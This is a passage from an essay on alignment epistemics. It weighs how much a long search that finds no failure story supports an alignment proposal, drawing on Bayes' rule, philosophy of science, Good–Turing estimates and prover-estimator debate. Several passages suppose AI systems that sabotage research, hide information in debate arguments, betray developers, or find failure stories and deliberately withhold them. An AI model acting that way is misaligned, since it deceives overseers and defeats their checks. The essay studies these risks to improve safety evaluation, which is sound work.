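Uncertified defenses tolerate larger changes, but they have drawbacks too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 models trained to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model correctly identified 93.6% of unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The robust model's accuracy fell to 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks that could change each color value by up to 8 of the 255 steps.

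For a given model, that last figure can only fall, if a better attack fools the model on more pictures, while a certified figure can only rise, if a better proof covers more of them. Builders who want to know what a future breaker can't do need a certified figure, even though it is usually lower.

### Why only some of the objections ended

| Contest | Is the claim exact? | Is there a covering argument? | Where can new objections come from? |
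|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's formula, restated | Yes | Yes | Only from changing the meaning of the words |
| Semantic security | Yes | Yes, if a problem is hard | The assumption, or leaks outside the model |
| Definitions of knowledge | Usually not | Only for the critic | Any gap between justification and truth |
| Uncertified classifiers | Fairly | No | Any permitted change that nobody has tried |
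| Certified classifiers | Yes | Yes | Changes beyond the certified distance |

Stating a claim exactly doesn't by itself end the objections to it. The problem behind SIKE was stated exactly, but nobody had an argument that ruled out every fast solution, and there was one. Cauchy's proof, by contrast, was meant to cover all polyhedra before mathematicians had settled what a polyhedron was, and its steps looked obvious to people picturing ordinary solids.

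Greater precision wouldn't protect most definitions of knowledge from counterexamples. Even if a philosopher states exactly what justification requires, Zagzebski's recipe will produce counterexamples as long as justified beliefs can be false and luck can make them true without affecting the justification. The philosopher has to remove this gap between justification and truth, which is a different task from answering the counterexamples.

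Certified classifiers also have a gap between what designers have proved and what people want. People want a classifier to ignore every change that they would ignore themselves. Because designers can define distance exactly, they have instead proved that the classifier ignores every change within a set distance. Objections have ended within that distance, and attackers now use changes that exceed it.

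Mathematicians could close a gap of this kind by restating the theorem. They were free to decide which polyhedra the formula covered, and excluding the picture frame harmed nobody. A builder can also restrict an alignment proposal to certain systems or uses, and may then be able to prove something about it. But the builder isn't free to decide what counts as harm, so a proof that leaves out some kind of harm doesn't address failure stories about that harm.

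## What a long search that finds no failure story shows

Suppose a team of breakers spends a year on a proposal and finds no failure story. The proposal has reached current exhaustion, and the builder would like to conclude that it has also reached full exhaustion, meaning that no plausible story exists. The more likely the team was to find a story if one existed, the more strongly the empty search supports this conclusion.

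### How much an empty search should change the odds

Imagine 100 proposals, of which 30 are sound, meaning here that they have no plausible failure story. A team examines them all and finds a failure story for 56 of the 70 unsound ones, or 80%. The 14 it misses and the 30 sound ones make up the 44 proposals that survive the search. A surviving proposal therefore has a 68% chance of being sound, up from 30% before the search.

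This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If p is the probability that no story exists and s is the chance that the team would find an existing one, the probability after an empty search is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68

Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* uses an equivalent formula for scientific theories with no known rivals, and calls s the *sensitivity* of the search. A high sensitivity can make up for a low starting probability. In one of Dellsén's examples, a starting probability of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.9 give a final probability of 0.71. But someone who thinks only one proposal in a hundred is sound should give a proposal that survives the 80% search a 5% chance of being sound.

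A second team helps if it makes different mistakes. If it independently finds failure stories for 80% of the 14 unsound proposals that the first team missed, about 2.8 remain, and the chance that a surviving proposal is sound rises to 91%. If it misses the same 14, the chance stays at 68%.

Real teams probably fall in between. Suppose 7 of the 14 missed stories depend on a concept that no human has. The second team finds 80% of the other 7, which brings the chance to 78%. Adding more human teams can't raise it above 30/37, or 81%. Entries in the ELK contest converged, which suggests that people with similar backgrounds tend to think of the same things.

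Nobody knows the sensitivity in advance, but researchers can estimate it by giving the breakers proposals with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws they find. If they find 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%. But somebody has already found the known flaws, so the flaws that nobody has found are probably harder to find, and 80% is probably too high.

### Alternatives that nobody had thought of

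The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that even excellent scientists are bad at this kind of search. Scientists often accept a theory after eliminating every rival they can think of, which is reliable only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mechanics, where Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. The evidence available when each theory was dominant also supported the later ones, which nobody had thought of yet.

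Stanford's most detailed cases come from nineteenth-century research on heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same part in the offspring. Parents' features would then directly cause their offspring's features. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford argues that Darwin missed a crucial alternative, in which the same inherited material causes the features of both parents and offspring.

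*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) describes two similar cases. Francis Galton assumed that units of heredity take effect automatically, and overlooked the possibility that a unit's effect depends on which other units are present. August Weismann never conceived of a way for a specialized cell to contain a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information. Later biologists accepted all these overlooked ideas, so they weren't far-fetched.

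A failure story is also a rival hypothesis about what training has produced, and breakers can overlook one in the same way. In *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi extends Stanford's argument from rival theories to objections in philosophy, and concludes that anticipating objections to a claim is not the same as supporting it. A builder may be able to answer every failure story told so far and still have no positive reason to think the proposal works.

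However, Ruhmkorff points out that Stanford concludes too much from these cases. They may show that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, but not that there are always more alternatives to notice. In Ruhmkorff's comparison, being bad at detecting tigers doesn't mean that there are probably always tigers around. The scientific community also fairly soon came up with the ideas that Darwin, Galton and Weismann had missed.

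Stanford's sample is also biased, because it includes only theories that scientists later replaced, so each had a missing rival. Nobody can add a current theory as a case with no missing rival, because nobody knows whether it has one.

Stanford's history is much stronger evidence about s in the formula than about p. If breakers find only 30% of the stories that exist, an empty search raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 30% to 38%. A low s therefore means that an empty search gives a builder little assurance, but it doesn't show that a failure story exists.

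Dellsén replies to Stanford that a search is more likely to find a rival theory if the subject is easy to think about, scientists are willing to consider alternatives, the community is large and skilled, and the search has lasted a long time. Past failures by a few people to find a rival are weak evidence about a theory that thousands have examined for a century.

This argument supports old physical theories better than new alignment proposals. Although the builder–breaker game encourages people to consider alternatives, few people have played it, and only for a few years. Some of the failure stories also concern minds that may use concepts unlike ours.

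### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists have sometimes trusted a theory for decades without being able to test it, partly because a long search had found no alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that such a search can support a theory, and stated the conditions under which it does. Their argument concerns the unknown number of alternatives that fit the existing evidence.

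Suppose a theory has either no alternatives or five, with equal probability. It has a 90% chance of being right if it has none and a 20% chance if it has five, so its overall chance before any search is 55%. If there are five alternatives, scientists have a 40% chance of missing them all. If they search and find none, it becomes more likely that none exist, and the chance that the theory is right rises to 70%.

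The general result has five conditions:

1. Once we know how many alternatives there are, learning that nobody has found one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is right.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes an empty search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be right.
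5. At least two numbers of alternatives are possible such that the smaller one makes both an empty search and a correct theory more likely.

Dawid and his coauthors extended the result to cases where there may be infinitely many alternatives. It fails only for someone who is *certain* that there are infinitely many. Similarly, a search that finds no failure story should make a person at least slightly more confident, unless they are certain that failure stories never run out.

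The number of alternatives also depends on how people count them. Dawid and colleagues count two theories as one if they differ only in a detail such as the mass of a particle. A breaker could turn one story into thousands by changing the date on which the AI betrays its developers. It makes more sense to count these as one story, especially since a single covering argument might deal with them all.

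The theorem gives no minimum for how much support the search provides, and raising a probability from 30% to 30.01% would satisfy it. An empty search may also support the less welcome conclusion that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. In the example with five alternatives, suppose the search is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there is an alternative to find, scientists always find one in an easy search but miss all five 80% of the time in a hard one, so the average chance of missing them is still 40%. An empty search then raises the chance that the search was hard from 50% to 64%, a proportionally slightly larger increase than the one for the theory.

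Dawid and colleagues suggest using a research program's record to judge which explanation is better. If similar theories with no known alternatives have usually made correct predictions, the field probably has few alternatives. Particle physicists argued this way for the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain particles get their mass, long before experimenters found the Higgs particle in 2012. Alignment researchers have no comparable record, because nobody has deployed a series of unbroken proposals on highly capable AI and seen how they turned out. Even in a field with a good record, a proposal that has survived scrutiny can still fail, as SIKE did in cryptography.

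Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, who think that only observations of what a theory describes can confirm it. If so, the proof can convince only people who already accept other kinds of confirmation. The objection matters less for a builder who only wants to know whether a failure story exists. A thorough search that finds none is ordinary evidence that there is none, just as thoroughly searching a room without finding your keys is evidence that they aren't there. An empiricist could still insist on testing the system before believing that it is safe.

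### Counting the kinds of story

When breakers do find stories, the stories may start to repeat, which is another kind of evidence. Suppose they report 40 stories of 12 kinds, and 4 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next story is of a new kind is then about 4/40, or 10%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

We can see why it works by picking one of the 40 reports at random and pretending that it hasn't arrived yet. That report would be of a new kind only if none of the other 39 were of the same kind, which is true of 4 of the 40.

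The estimate assumes that the next report comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If all the breakers so far were machine-learning researchers, the estimate may be far too low once a cryptographer joins. The estimate is zero when every kind seen so far has appeared at least twice, but a new kind is still possible. If each story had a 7% chance of being a new kind, breakers would still produce 40 familiar stories in a row about 5% of the time.

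More importantly, the estimate describes what breakers report, not how often a system will fail. Suppose half of all stories about the SmartVault involve a fake picture in front of the camera, and none involve the fact about transistors that no human knows. If the vault's AI finds the transistor trick and uses it every time, the vault is certain to fail, but the Good–Turing estimate could still be zero. Conversely, breakers might keep inventing new kinds of story that are all so improbable that the total risk is tiny.

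### Flaws that nobody can locate

Breakers can miss a failure story because they don't think of it, but they can also know that an argument for safety is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this problem in experiments on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges which is right. People played the debaters, and many of the questions were about physics.

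Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors smaller than itself, and offers two subclaims: there are none below some number X, and none above it. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. Anyone who could always tell which could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

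Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to reject this particular trick, but the physics arguments were harder to deal with. For every physics question they had been studying, it seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. The debater ends up with many useful false claims but doesn't know which ones they are, and so can't reveal them.

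A builder's argument for a proposal could have the same defect, even if the builder is honest. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and breakers have time to check 50 at random. They would miss the mistake 95% of the time. If they initially gave the argument a 30% chance of being sound, finding nothing would raise that to only 31%.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that a dishonest debater gains little from hiding a mistake this way. One AI, Alice, is the prover, and another, Bob, is the estimator:

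1. Alice answers a question and breaks the argument for her answer into a few subclaims.
2. Bob states how probable each subclaim is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach something a person can judge directly.
5. Alice earns points when Bob's estimates turn out to be wrong in the direction she predicted, and the points depend on how wrong they were.

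Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. Under the old rules, Bob had to find the false subclaim. Now Alice has to find a serious error in Bob's estimates, which she can't do without knowing which subclaim is false.

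Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can hold his own on average with not much more computing power than Alice. But their limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to use only a few per round.

Alice also needs a *stable* argument to win when she is honest. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims create only a small doubt about its conclusion. An argument that needs ten subclaims to all be true can be unstable, because a 5% doubt about each can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A 5% doubt about each study then creates at most a 20% doubt, because many studies would have to be wrong at once to overturn the majority.

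The new rules therefore reject some correct arguments, including some where the AI could answer every subclaim correctly, but they also prevent an argument from winning just because nobody can find its flaw. This is a better way to treat a builder's argument than accepting it when a search finds no failure story. It also gives builders a reason to look for several independent grounds for safety, as Demski recommended.

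It still falls short of Christiano's worst-case standard, because the guarantee is an average over many questions and the judge may get a particular question wrong. Readers should also be cautious about proofs that no one has broken, because an earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The error came from a faulty definition of stability, and three of the six authors found and fixed it.

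### Doubts that engineers haven't identified

Safety engineers have a method called eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers list reasons to doubt a safety claim, called defeaters, and become more confident as they eliminate them. Suppose the claim is that the SmartVault's alarm sounds whenever someone forces the door, and the evidence is a hundred successful tests. There are three ways to attack it:

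- The claim may be false, for instance because the alarm doesn't work in a power cut.
- The evidence may be bad, if the test records come from an older version of the software.
- The evidence may be good but insufficient, if the testers only ever used a crowbar.

Engineers can report progress as the number of defeaters (doubts) they have eliminated out of the number they have identified. But "12 out of 12" looks the same whether they searched for an afternoon or five years. A careless team can even get a perfect score more easily, because it identifies fewer doubts to eliminate.

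Assurance 2.0 requires engineers to claim that their list of defeaters is complete. They can't support that claim with the list itself, so they have to describe who took part in the search, what method they used, and how well it has worked on similar systems. These details are evidence about the search's sensitivity, which the Bayesian calculation needs and a count of eliminated defeaters doesn't provide.

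Researchers have begun to write arguments of this kind for AI. In 2025 Marie Buhl and three colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They proposed training the system through debate, and their case rests on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will stay about as honest once deployed, and the company can tolerate some errors.

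Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who include one of the sketch's authors, wrote that the sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". Two of the problems they want to solve are that human judges make systematic mistakes and that debaters can hide information in their subclaims. Naming these problems makes the case more useful, because other researchers know what to work on, but they still can't tell how many problems nobody has named.

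### When the breakers are AI systems

AI breakers could make searches much more sensitive. Starting from a 30% chance that a proposal is sound, an empty search has these effects:

| Chance that the breaker finds an existing story | Chance that an unbroken proposal is sound |
|---|---|
| 9% | 32% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% |

The first row uses a figure from early 2025. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues gave AI models 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked for inputs that would make the programs fail. The mistakes were subtle, and half the programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing one. The best models found a suitable input for about 9% of the programs, although their contest ratings suggested that they could solve nearly half of the problems. Showing the models a correct solution hardly helped.

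That result is now mainly of historical interest. AI systems have since proved VP ≠ VNP, and they are probably far better at finding mistakes too. A search that finds no failure story should therefore be stronger evidence when a current model runs it than when a model from early 2025 did, at least on problems like those in the contests.

It is less clear how much a long search that finds no failure story should count as evidence for an alignment proposal. Sinha and colleagues could run each program and see whether it failed, and a computer can check a mathematical proof in Lean. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes work that people can check with experiments or formal methods from conceptual work, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. People have a much weaker record of agreeing on conceptual questions. Many failure stories are conceptual,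 so developers will find it harder to train AI systems to produce good ones, or to measure how many the systems miss.

A thousand copies of the same model can explore more possibilities than one, but they are less independent than a thousand separate teams. If training left the model unable to think of a certain kind of failure story, all thousand copies may miss it. A breaker from another company might help more, though perhaps not much if both companies trained their models on similar data.

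An AI breaker may also find a failure story and not report it. Carlsmith warns that AI systems with goals of their own might deliberately withhold good alignment research or sabotage it. Suppose a breaker would find 95% of existing stories but has a 30% chance of hiding what it finds. The chance that it reports an existing story is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%. If it reports none, the chance that the proposal is sound rises to only 56%, compared with 68% if an honest team that would find 80% of existing stories reports none.

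Developers can still benefit from a breaker they don't trust, because they can check any failure story it tells. If it reports none, they have no similar way to check whether it really tried to find one. Stronger breakers are therefore immediately useful for refuting proposals, but a search that finds nothing shouldn't count for much in a proposal's favor unless developers have reason to think the breaker was trying.

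Finding no failure story is also weaker evidence that a proposal is sound if the builder has used the same breakers too often. In the example of 100 proposals, the team broke 56. Suppose the builder keeps revising each broken proposal until the team can't break it. Each revision has a 5% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of having a flaw that this team misses. Otherwise the team breaks it again. Eventually all 100 proposals survive, but only about 41 are sound, so the chance that a survivor is sound falls from 68% to 41%. An AI builder could go through these revisions very quickly. To guard against this, developers can keep some breakers away from the proposal until the builder has finished revising it.
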